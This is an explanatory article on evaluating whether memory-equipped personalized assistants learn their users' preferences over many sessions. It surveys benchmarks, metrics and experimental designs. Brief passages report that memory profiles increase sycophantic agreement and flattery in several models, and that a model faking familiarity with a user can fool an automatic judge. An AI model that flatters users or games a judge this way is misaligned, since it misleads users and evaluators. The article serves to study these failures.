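# Measuring whether personalized assistants improve their model of a user across sessions

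## What would it mean for an assistant to know its user better over time?

A personalized assistant is a chatbot or software agent, built on a large language model, that keeps information about a user between conversations and uses it to tailor later replies and actions to that person. ChatGPT and Gemini both have features that do this. These features are meant to save people from repeating themselves and to make the assistant more helpful in the tenth conversation than in the first. It is hard to measure whether they do, partly because "knowing the user" can mean several things.

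Nora, an invented user, runs purchasing for a small manufacturer. In session 1 she asks for the gist of a supplier contract, gets six paragraphs, and replies that she only needs the price and the notice period. The assistant saves a note that she prefers short answers. In session 2, at home, she asks why her sourdough keeps collapsing. The assistant sends two lines, and she has to ask four follow-up questions. In session 3, back at work, she tells the assistant that she wants short answers for work. In session 8 she mentions that she has been promoted and now defends purchasing decisions to the board. She doesn't say that she wants different answers, but from then on she needs the reasoning behind each recommendation, because the board will ask her for it.

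A session is one self-contained conversation or task. When it ends, only the assistant's memory carries over, as stored notes, searchable past conversations or adjusted model parameters. The user model is the information about Nora in that memory that the assistant uses to predict what she wants.

Nora's remark in session 3 states a preference, while her follow-up questions in session 2 only imply one. Implied preferences are harder to pick up. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 preferences in four styles from explicit to implicit, and model performance dropped as the wording became less direct. Implied preferences also matter a great deal, since users seldom spell out the tone or length they like. Stated preferences also differ in how much they reveal. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people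 said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but people's relative priorities among broad qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict that weight. An assistant can probably learn more from Nora's complaint about the contract summary than from a settings page on which she ranks helpfulness above creativity.

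### The gap between the user and the user model

Let u(t) stand for Nora's true preferences at session t. It helps to picture a table with one entry for each context and each aspect of the assistant's behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, use this form in their benchmark MemPABench: two contexts (work and personal life) and 14 attributes, so 28 entries per user. Let û(t) be the assistant's estimate, the same table filled in with what the user model leads the assistant to predict. The gap between them is

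G(t) = Σ w(i) · [û(i, t) ≠ u(i, t)]

where i runs over the entries, the bracket equals 1 when the two tables differ on entry i (a blank counts as a difference) and 0 when they agree, and the weights w(i), which sum to 1, express how much each entry matters in later sessions. The assistant comes to know its user better if G(t) falls as sessions accumulate.

Suppose Nora's table has four equally weighted entries: answer length at work, answer length at home, and, for each context, whether the assistant should check with her before sending a message. At the start, û is blank and G is 1. The note from session 1 gets work length right and home length wrong, so G falls to 3/4. If the assistant learns the correct home length from the sourdough conversation, G falls to 1/2. The promotion then changes the work length entry in u, and G returns to 3/4 even though the assistant has forgotten nothing.

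A blank entry and a wrong one count the same in this sum, but they affect the assistant differently. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a "user-model gap" as the part of the user's preferences still missing from the assistant's estimate, which includes blanks but not errors. When an entry is blank, the assistant falls back on the language model's default behaviour, and it can still ask if the answer would be useful enough in later sessions to justify interrupting the user. A wrong entry looks like knowledge, so the assistant may keep acting on it without ever testing it again, and the error then persists.

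Changes like Nora's are common enough to matter. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The preferences concerned everyday matters such as food, risk and planning, so the figure may not apply to answer length. Where preferences change like this, an assistant has to keep learning just to stop its gap from growing.

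### Recalling, applying, believing and pleasing

Most published scores measure something easier than G(t). An assistant can recall what Nora said, apply it, hold a correct belief about what she wants now, or please her, and each of these can improve while the others stand still. Only the correct belief is what G(t) tracks. ("Belief" is shorthand here for an entry in û and implies nothing about an inner life.)

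After session 8, Nora's assistant may be able to quote her session 3 remark word for word and still be wrong about her. HorizonBench tests such cases directly. Li and colleagues gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. Choosing among five replies, the models picked the right one 27% and 58% of the time, no better than with the full six-month history. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. The models had the evidence but failed to draw the inference. The questions are hard by design, because the benchmark keeps only those that five other models got wrong without the history. But people can mostly make the inference: on a sample of 60, the majority of three annotators chose the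 intended new preference in 87% of cases. An assistant could also lose the whole transcript of session 3, keep only the line "short at work", and be right about Nora until her promotion.

An assistant may also have a correct belief about its user but fail to act on it in the reply. In one MemPABench condition, Li and colleagues told the assistants exactly which setting the user wanted. For five difficult settings, including terse answers and hidden reasoning, the assistants selected the right one 96% of the time, but only 59% of the replies scored 4 or more out of 5 for following it. For example, one assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section giving three reasons.

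The opposite failure is to apply a preference too faithfully. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, added one line to the assistant's memory, saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, and then posed 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. The share of answers missing a critical piece of information rose from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A short answer can still include the critical information. On a question about where to set up a generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept the safety distance in a 23-word answer. A test that only checked whether answers had become shorter would have counted the incomplete ones as successes.

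Pleasing the user is the loosest of the four. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship questions with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose from day to day, as did their sense of closeness. People in the personalized groups noticed the personalization, but these measures rose about as much for people whose chatbot kept nothing between sessions. So Nora's satisfaction could improve for a week while G(t) didn't change.

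Memory can also make an assistant agree with its user when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, with an increase in all 14 models tested. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and measured flattery and mirroring separately. Memory profiles increased flattering agreement in several models (by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no significant change in GPT 5.1). Mirroring of political views increased only where the model had inferred those views correctly, whereas flattery did not require an accurate user model.

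Users also don't always prefer answers that draw on what the assistant knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with their personal memories and one without. When the assistant had an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%.

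### Why most tests invent the user

Computing G(t) requires u(t), which nobody has for a real person. The conversation log isn't enough to determine it, because the same history fits several different sequences of preferences. In session 8, for example, Nora never says that her wishes about answers changed.

Asking a user about her preferences is of limited help, because people can misjudge them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the main reason they would want AI help with a piece of writing, but their actual choices depended most on effort and had almost no relation to urgency. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better by making choices than by describing what they wanted, and that they often did not realise which method worked better for them.

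Choices are also noisy. When ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which a rater scored identical content differently. It classifies 25 as "non-attitudes", ratings with no real preference behind them, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. More data per person would help, but a lot is needed. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people cared about length, but could not estimate individual weights well from a median of six conversations per person.

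Users also adapt their prompts to the system. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) includes this complication in a formal model of evaluation. By session 10, Nora may have started ending every work request with the length she wants. She would then make fewer corrections even if û had not changed.

Most researchers therefore write down u(t) first and then generate a synthetic user who behaves accordingly. This gives the evaluator an exact answer key, but the key describes an invented person. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Of these, 18 used synthetic users and two ran studies with real end users.

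### Simulated users, judges, probes and reference conditions

Evaluators usually replace Nora with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person whose preferences they know. It is hard to make the simulated user show those preferences without stating them. In MemPABench, Gemini 3.8 Flash plays four users modelled on television characters, with names and places changed so that the assistant cannot guess their tastes from what it has read about the show. The simulated user reacts to what the assistant does, and may react more sharply the third time it makes the same mistake. Automatic checks block any message that names the preferred setting. Wu and colleagues are stricter and leave the hidden preferences out of the simulated user's instructions. Separate software supplies the answer only when the assistant asks a question that matches one of those preferences.

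When there are thousands of replies to assess, another language model usually judges whether each one suits the user. This is convenient, but the judge can be fooled. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen-3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. A judge rating personalization from 1 to 10 still rated its reply above a generic one. The paper reports the comparison tersely, so the gap could be 1.78 points, or the two figures could be 1.78 and 0.81.

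Balepur and colleagues had judges predict how satisfied their interviewees would be, and none did better than always guessing the most common rating. Evaluators can do without a judge when the task allows it. Wu and colleagues, for example, use a program to check whether the assistant's first relevant action matches the one the hidden preference requires.

Testing can also change what it measures. If an evaluator stops at session 5 to see which answer length the assistant picks, and Nora reacts, the assistant gets extra information about her preference. A probe avoids this by running a short test on a frozen copy of the assistant's memory, which the evaluator then discards. MemPABench runs 33 probes per simulated user, five just before a preference changes and 28 after the last session. It repeats each probe three times because the assistants' behaviour varies from run to run.

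A probe score means little without a comparison. In the no-memory condition, the same assistant starts with nothing carried over from earlier sessions, so its score reflects how well the model's default habits happen to suit its users. In the oracle condition, the evaluator tells the assistant the true preference. This sets the relevant part of the gap to zero, so any remaining failure is a failure to apply the preference.

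Li and colleagues averaged results over four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and found that assistants without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. With the oracle, the figure was about 99%. The best of the four memory systems, a plain notes file that the assistant reads in full, reached 59.2%. That is about a fifth of the way from the no-memory score to the oracle score, so the percentage alone could make the assistant seem to know its user better than it does.

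## What do tests of remembered preferences show?

Most published tests of personalization give every assistant the same fixed set of pre-written conversations, and the assistant then answers a question as if it had taken part in them. *AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, uses this design even though its stated ideal is an agent that learns from live interaction with a user over a long period. Live sessions are expensive and hard to scale, and they vary too much in length and content for others to reproduce the results.

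To build a test of remembered preferences, the evaluator first writes a user profile that includes some preferences. A language model then generates past sessions in which the user states or hints at those preferences, usually with unrelated conversations mixed in. Finally, the evaluator writes a question in the user's voice that the assistant needs one of the preferences to answer well. The question must not give the preference away, and a sensible answer from someone who doesn't know the user should usually be wrong. Otherwise the assistant could pass using only common sense.

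### A question about Japanese food

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions. In one pair, the user starts by saying that they dislike seafood because of an allergy. Up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated exchanges follow, taken from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The user then asks which Japanese dishes to try on a trip. An assistant that ignores the allergy will probably suggest sushi.

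Each preference also comes in two implied forms. In one, the user turns down an option, for example the seafood platter when the assistant offers four dinners. In the other, the user reveals the preference in passing, in a single sentence of a longer conversation.

Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judges the reply by four yes-or-no questions: whether it violates the preference, acknowledges it, makes one up, and helps the user. Suggesting sushi without mentioning the allergy counts as unawareness of the preference, suggesting it right after acknowledging the allergy counts as inconsistency, and declining to suggest anything counts as unhelpfulness. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found 5% wrong.

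The result that made PrefEval known is that most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns, unless the prompt told them to consider it. The detailed scores are a little less bleak. For six models from the Claude 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, accuracy at that point was 10–17% for stated preferences and 6–11% for implied ones. Zhao and colleagues also ran several newer models on restaurant questions alone, with and without a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences:

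| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

The reminder contains no information about seafood, so if it raises GPT-4o's score from 7% to 98%, the model could already find the preference but wasn't using it. After 300 turns the reminder helps much less, so finding the preference is also a problem by then. Because all of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, their scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

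Question format affects scores about as much as the choice of model does. After ten turns, Claude 3 Sonnet picked the correct option out of four 74% of the time, but only 13% of its written answers followed the stated preference.

Guo and colleagues found a likely reason for some of that difference while building their benchmark, RealPref. When a multiple-choice question tests a dislike, all three wrong options contain the disliked thing, so even a model with no information about the user can pick out the right one. They therefore added true-or-false questions that show one option at a time, and scores on these were mostly closer to chance.

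### Preferences that the assistant has to work out

RealPref has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of these come up in the user's past conversations, and the other three follow from them by analogy. Users express their preferences in four styles, ranging from a plain statement to experiences spread over several sessions. In an example of the latter, a user plans to try the gym, later admits that they can't stick to it, and later still mentions enjoying a group dance class, so no single session contains the preference.

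Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of unrelated conversation, up to a total of 247,000 tokens. Longer histories lowered the scores. Moving the unrelated material to the end while keeping the length at 142,000 tokens also lowered them, so the distance between the last clue and the question matters too. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored much higher than the other models in written answers. The others, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, seem to have made little use of the preferences unless reminded.

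*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests preferences that depend on context, like Nora's wish for short answers at work and longer ones at home. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. CUPID has 756 histories of eight sessions each. In every session, a simulated user scores the replies from 1 to 10 and gives hints until a reply deserves a 10. A third of the histories contain a conflicting preference from another context, and another third contain an opposite preference that the user previously held in the same context.

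Each model has to write down the preference that applies to a new request. GPT-4o breaks this answer and the true preference into checklists and compares them. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference's items that the model found. None of the ten models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, got above 50% precision or 65% recall. The histories averaged only about 8,200 tokens, so length is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. These are early-2025 models, so the test needs repeating on newer ones.

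Scores are much higher on *PERMA*, a more recent benchmark by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They generated histories for ten users from 808 events, such as planning a trip or looking for a film, in which preferences emerge and get more specific. The assistant chooses among eight replies that differ in whether they complete the task, fit the user's preferences and sound confident. Given the whole history, Kimi-K2.5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 78.0%. A model can rule out some replies because they are incomplete or hesitant, so it may earn part of that score without knowing anything about the user.

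Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini extracts chosen by memory systems instead of the full history. The best system, MemOS, reached 81.1% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the other dedicated memory systems scored between 65.5% and 73.3%. The researcher who led the paper introducing MemOS also co-wrote PERMA. Written replies were harder than multiple choice. With MemOS, the first reply satisfied a simulated user 54.8% of the time, falling to 30.6% when the request drew on several topics. Multiple-choice accuracy on those multi-topic requests was 73.2%.

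All these conversations are at least partly synthetic, and invented users may reveal themselves more readily than real ones. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, although GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions. It scored each stage of remembering separately, which shows where errors occur. Given one relevant memory among 1,000 irrelevant ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash found it about 94–95% of the time. Extracting memories from the conversations was harder. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the information that users gave directly and 0.3% of what they only implied. The extraction scores are rough, because the judge model agreed with human experts in only 73% of extraction cases.

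### When the assistant should leave a preference out

An assistant could do well on PrefEval by applying every preference it knows to every request. *PairPref* (2026) notes that PrefEval tests whether models follow preferences but not whether they ignore preferences that don't apply. Remembering preferences doesn't ensure that a model will use them only where they fit. In *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests this ability, all ten models could recall every target preference but still had trouble deciding when to use them.

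The PersonaMem series has moved in the same direction. Of the two versions released in 2025, the first mainly tested whether assistants could track preferences over many sessions, and the second whether they could infer implied ones. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added tests of excessive personalization. One of their examples is a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in facial surgery. They built 200 users from social media records, pooling the activity of about ten real people for each group of similar users, and had GPT-5.5 expand these into histories across six apps.

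Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 38.0% of the checks on sensitive life events when it read the full history, but over 60% when it worked from a summary it had written. Across three tests of restraint, summaries raised Gemini's score from 57.0% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4% to 71.0%. GPT-5.5 relied on a short-term interest that had expired in 51.4% of answers when it used the memory system Mem0, compared with 25.7% when it used its own summary.

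Claude Opus 4.8, searching the records through Claude Code, had the best overall score at 53.7%. GPT-5.5 with the full history scored 53.4%. These scores date from August 2026, and newer models have come out since. They can't be compared with PERMA's 88%, because they average results from tasks as different as answering a question, ranking posts and deciding whether to send an unprompted warning.

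The benchmarks also use conflicting standards for a good answer. RealPref's scoring guide gives credit for mentioning the preference behind a recommendation, while PersonaMem-v3 counts "I know you like X" as a failure. Users' preferences may match PersonaMem-v3's standard more often than automatic judges' choices do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted which of two answers a user preferred only 58.1% of the time, and the automatic judges were more likely than users to choose answers that used memories.

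### Why one score at the end cannot show improvement

Fixed-history tests show whether a model can find a preference already in the record and use it in a reply. An assistant without this ability has little chance of knowing Nora better in session 10 than in session 1, but having it doesn't mean the assistant has improved.

Suppose three assistants read the same 20 sessions and each answers 70% of the questions correctly at the end. The first scored 40% with no history and reached 70% after session 2. The second stayed near 40% until session 18. The third learned nothing, but scored 70% from the start because its default habits happened to suit this user. In real use, the first assistant would have served the user well for most of the sessions and the second for hardly any, but the three can't be distinguished by their final scores. A final score also wouldn't show that a fourth assistant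 had reached 85% after session 5 and then lost part of what it knew. HorizonBench has this limitation too, because its 25 models each read six months of conversation before making one choice per question.

A partial remedy is to test copies of the assistant that have seen different amounts of the history. The evaluator gives one copy only session 1, another the first five sessions and a third all 20. A fourth copy, with no history, serves as the no-memory condition. All the copies should get the same questions, or at least equally hard ones, because a change in difficulty can raise or lower the score without any learning. The answer key has to match the point where each copy's history stops, since a preference that is correct after session 5 may be out of date after session 20.

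PERMA comes closest to this. Liu and colleagues cut the histories at ten points and asked only about topics that had already come up. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with the full history so far or with extracts chosen in three different ways:

| Share of history | Questions | Full history | Plain text search | LightMem | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 75.7% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
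| 40% | 128 | 75.8% | 72.7% | 61.7% | 76.6% |
| 70% | 141 | 75.9% | 73.1% | 65.3% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 141 | 74.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% | 79.4% |

The three memory methods start level and finish up to 16 points apart, which a test at either end alone would miss. Most of the rise in the MemOS column comes while the set of questions is still growing from 37 to 141, so it may not show learning. From 70% onward the questions are the same, and the scores barely move. A score of 79% on 141 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the small changes there mean little. The largest rise from 70% onward was from 80.9% to 85.1%, for MemOS in a version with messier user messages. PERMA also asks some questions before the relevant sessions, some just after them and some at the end of the history. Every memory system did worse at the end than just after the relevant sessions, which suggests forgetting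 or interference from later topics.

Other benchmarks vary the amount of history without following its order so closely. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), the first few items from a user's history quickly improved Qwen3-8B's answers to personal questions, and then the gains levelled off. In *APeB* (2026), where models choose the right item for a user from a list of candidates, increasing the history from 60 records to 240 didn't improve results. More sessions therefore don't automatically make a better user model. We can't tell from the curve alone whether a plateau means that the assistant has learned all it needs or that it can't use the rest.

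Jiang and colleagues tested the second possibility by letting GPT-5.5 keep a summary of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048. The share of facts that survived later rewriting rose from 63.2% to 90.8%, but overall accuracy changed only modestly, and the model still did worse on evidence from the middle of the history.

Stopping the history early also doesn't solve the more basic problem that the assistant took no part in the conversations. If Nora's first session were part of a fixed history, every assistant would read the same six-paragraph summary and the same complaint about it. An assistant that would have asked "Do you want short answers for everything, or just for contracts?" can't ask it, and reads about the sourdough mix-up that its question would have prevented. AMemGym, a benchmark in which the assistant takes part in the conversations, argues against fixed histories partly for this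 reason.

Letting the assistant ask questions at the end of a fixed history doesn't solve this either. In *iPrefBench* (2026), phone-operating agents could question the user before or during a task. With more history, they asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were necessary, because the agents no longer asked for what the record already contained. But they hardly got better at satisfying preferences they could learn only by asking.

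## How is improvement from session to session measured?

The most direct way to measure improvement is to have an assistant hold successive sessions with the same user and score each one. Plotting the scores against session number gives a learning curve. Running the same sessions in the no-memory condition shows how much of any rise comes from easier tasks.

### A user who insists

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 100 simulated users. Each has a persona and three preferences about how an assistant should communicate, such as at most three sentences per reply, numbered steps or no pleasantries. Each user brings the assistant 20 problems, one per session. The study repeated this with five sets of questions, covering mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge, so every assistant went through 10,000 sessions.

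Only the user sees the problem, so the assistant has to ask about it. The user keeps a draft answer, hidden from the assistant, and updates it only when a reply is helpful and fits all three preferences. Otherwise the user leaves the draft unchanged and demands a better reply. If Nora behaved like this, she would ignore a correct notice period because it came in the fourth paragraph. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people can often use a badly presented answer, but they made the rule strict so that breaking a preference would have a visible penalty.

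Each session is scored on three measures. Task success is the accuracy of the user's final draft answer. User effort is the number of times the user had to correct the assistant for breaking a preference. Conversation length is the number of messages from both sides, up to a limit of 20.

The assistant with memory writes notes on the user's preferences after each session and reads them at the start of the next. After 20 sessions the notes averaged 216 tokens, about a hundredth of the length of the conversations. These are the averages over all sessions, without and with memory:

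| Model | Task success | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.78% → 46.38% | 2.98 → 1.96 | 15.96 → 14.53 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.35% → 45.47% | 3.00 → 2.65 | 15.42 → 14.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.04% → 35.51% | 2.63 → 2.11 | 15.65 → 14.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.21% → 35.18% | 2.67 → 2.62 | 14.81 → 14.70 |

Memory slightly lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's task success. After Mehri and colleagues trained the model to write better notes, its success rose to 39.64% and corrections fell to 2.01, so poor notes were probably the problem. All four models are now old, and the table is better evidence about the method than about current assistants.

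The correction count needs to be paired with another measure, because it also falls when users give up correcting. The measures can disagree even within this benchmark. When Llama-3.3-70B was given its last three conversations in full instead of notes, users working on logic problems corrected it less often than with notes (1.68 times versus 1.89), but they solved slightly fewer problems than with no memory.

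### The gain at each session

An average over 20 sessions doesn't show whether the twentieth went better than the second. Mehri and colleagues therefore calculate a difference for every session number i:

Δ(i) = average score with memory at session i − average score without memory at session i

The subtraction removes differences in difficulty that affect both assistants equally. In session 1 the notes are empty, so Δ(1) should be close to zero. If memory increasingly helps, Δ rises for task success and falls below zero for corrections and length.

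For Llama-3.3-70B, the differences in corrections and length grew fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off over the last ten. This is expected when users have three fixed preferences and object whenever the assistant breaks one, because a few sessions reveal nearly everything about those preferences.

The difference in task success also rose, but unevenly, and in some sessions it was close to zero. Much of this unevenness could be chance. Each point on the curve averages 500 sessions, so a success rate of about 45% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so an average gain of 4.6 points is hard to detect in any single session. An evaluator needs more users or has to pool neighbouring sessions to get a clear curve for task success.

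In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Their benchmark has 26 series of tasks. Each task runs in a fresh session, and the later tasks depend on something saved earlier, such as a preference, a procedure or a correction. They ran the later tasks with and without access to the saved material, keeping the prompt, tools and grading the same. Access raised the scores of all seven models, by 0.13 (MiniMax-M2.7) to 0.24 (GPT-5.4) on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks that needed a remembered fact or preference, GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 without access and 0.85 with it.

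The gain also depends on the software around the model. With MiniMax-M2.7 in an agent framework called Agent-Zero, saved experience lowered the score by 0.08. Xue and colleagues' own framework raised MiniMax-M2.7's gain from 0.13 to 0.15, but they don't treat this as a stable improvement because the gains varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs. Their benchmark averages the gain over later tasks, so it can't show whether an agent keeps improving after the first few sessions.

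### Told the preferences in advance

Mehri and colleagues also ran an oracle condition, in which Llama-3.3-70B got the user's three preferences at the start of every session. They meant this as an upper limit, but the assistant with memory matched it, with average task success of 46.4% across the five question sets, compared with 46.3% for the oracle. On the harder mathematics set, the assistant with memory scored two points higher. They think the assistant's notes were more useful than the bare preferences because the notes also recorded when each preference applied and what had satisfied the user before.

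Corrections show that the assistant with memory still had something to learn, which task success alone would not show. Users corrected it 2.0 times per session, compared with 1.6 times for the informed assistant and 3.0 times for the one without memory. The notes therefore closed about three quarters of the gap, even though the average includes early sessions in which they contained little or nothing.

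Llama-3.3-70B's success rate was 62% with simulated users who had no preferences. It fell to 42% when the users had preferences, and rose only to 46% when the assistant was told those preferences. Most of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of solving the problem while following the preferences, which a better user model wouldn't necessarily fix.

### Three sessions with real people

Nineteen people with backgrounds in computing or electrical engineering took part in a smaller version of the test. Each completed four series of three sessions in about an hour and a half. Two series were about coding and two mixed writing, mathematics and coding, and in each pair one assistant had memory and the other didn't. Mehri and colleagues assigned the preferences, such as seeing pseudocode before the real code, and participants could add their own. These are the mean satisfaction ratings, on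 a scale from 1 to 5:

| Series | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 3.42 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Coding, without memory | 3.79 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| Mixed, with memory | 3.63 | 3.79 | 4.26 |
| Mixed, without memory | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.53 |

In the coding series, the difference between the two assistants' ratings (Δ) rose by 1.63 points, from −0.37 to +1.26. Only 0.47 of that came from higher ratings for the assistant with memory, and the other 1.16 came from lower ratings for the one without, although that assistant had not changed. People may have got tired of repeating themselves or found the later problems more frustrating, since each session used a different kind of task. Δ can therefore grow a lot while the assistant with memory gets only a little better, so both assistants' ratings are worth plotting alongside Δ.

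Conversations also became shorter with memory, from an average of 7.95 turns to 6.26 in coding and from 7.68 to 4.68 in the mixed series. Without memory, they went from 9.68 to 10.05 in coding and from 8.68 to 7.05 in the mixed series. Participants said that the assistant followed a preference better when they restated it than when the assistant relied on its notes. Three sessions in one sitting can show that notes carry over, but they are weak evidence about an assistant that someone uses for months.

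### Sixty sessions and 43 preferences

Three preferences are quick to learn, so *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer and harder test, with 60 simulated users, 60 sessions each and an average of 43 preferences per user. Many of these preferences apply only in certain situations. For example, one user wants capital letters for keywords in database queries and at most three sentences in reply to a "quick question".

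The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, working on mathematics and coding problems. The new method, VARS, stores each preference separately and learns from each user's reactions which ones to bring up. Hao and colleagues measure effort by the number of tokens the user writes, so their figures aren't comparable with the correction counts above.

| Memory | Task success | Sessions that ran out of turns | User tokens per session | Success in the last 30 sessions |
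|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 | 54.1% |
| Notes after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 | 51.8% |
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 | not reported |
| Ordinary search over stored preferences | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 | 51.7% |

Memory barely changed task success here. VARS's lead over session notes was not statistically significant (p = 0.276), but it did significantly reduce unfinished sessions and user tokens (p = 0.046 and p = 0.021 in one-sided tests). Low user effort can accompany poor service, since users wrote least when the assistant used ordinary search, the method that ran out of turns most often.

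The two halves of the run contain equally many sessions, so the table implies that VARS's success fell from about 56.3% in the first half to 54.1% in the second. With session notes, it fell from about 57.0% to 51.8%. Hao and colleagues nevertheless take VARS's lead in the last 30 sessions as a sign that it keeps learning. Success may have fallen because the later problems were harder, or because the accumulated preferences interfered. The no-memory assistant's score in the second half would help show which explanation is right, which is why Δ(i) is more useful than a late score alone.

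### What a slope can and can't show

Some researchers reduce the learning curve to one number. In *LikeBench* (2025), Rahman, Sun and colleagues have five models talk to 50 simulated users for ten sessions of five turns each. The simulated user, played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rates each reply from 1 to 5 on up to seven aspects, including tone, length, humour and how well the explanation suits the user's knowledge. The session's likability score, L(s), is the average of these ratings.

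The improvement rate is the slope of the straight line that fits the session scores best, in the sense of making the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible:

β = Σ (s − s̄)(L(s) − L̄) / Σ (s − s̄)²

Here s is the session number, s̄ is the average session number, and L̄ is the average score. A β of 0.1 means likability rises by a tenth of a point per session. Rahman and colleagues also report R², which measures how closely the scores follow the line.

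For the normalized improvement rate, they first rescale each model's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

L′(s) = (L(s) − min L) / (max L − min L)

They then fit the line to L′. If all the scores are equal, they set the rate to 0.

A few invented results on a scale from 0 to 100 show what these numbers leave out:

| Scores in three sessions | Average | Slope | Normalized slope |
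|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 61, 62 | 61 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 60.0, 60.1, 60.2 | 60.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 30 | 0.5 |

An assistant that rises from 60 to 62 ranks higher by slope than one that scores 80 every time, though any user would be better off with the second. The formula is correct, since only the first assistant improved, but ranking by slope doesn't measure how well assistants serve people, and it favours those that start badly.

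Normalization also discards the size of the improvement. A rise from 60.0 to 60.2 gets the same normalized slope as a rise from 20 to 80. With three sessions, the normalized slope is always 0.5 if the first score is the lowest and the last is the highest, whatever the middle score is. In LikeBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 all had a normalized slope of exactly 0.5 over the first three sessions, while their ordinary slopes ranged from 0.09 to 0.16.

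| Model | Average likability | Slope, sessions 1–3 | Slope, sessions 3–6 | Slope, sessions 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.94 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.83 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.67 | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.39 | 0.16 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
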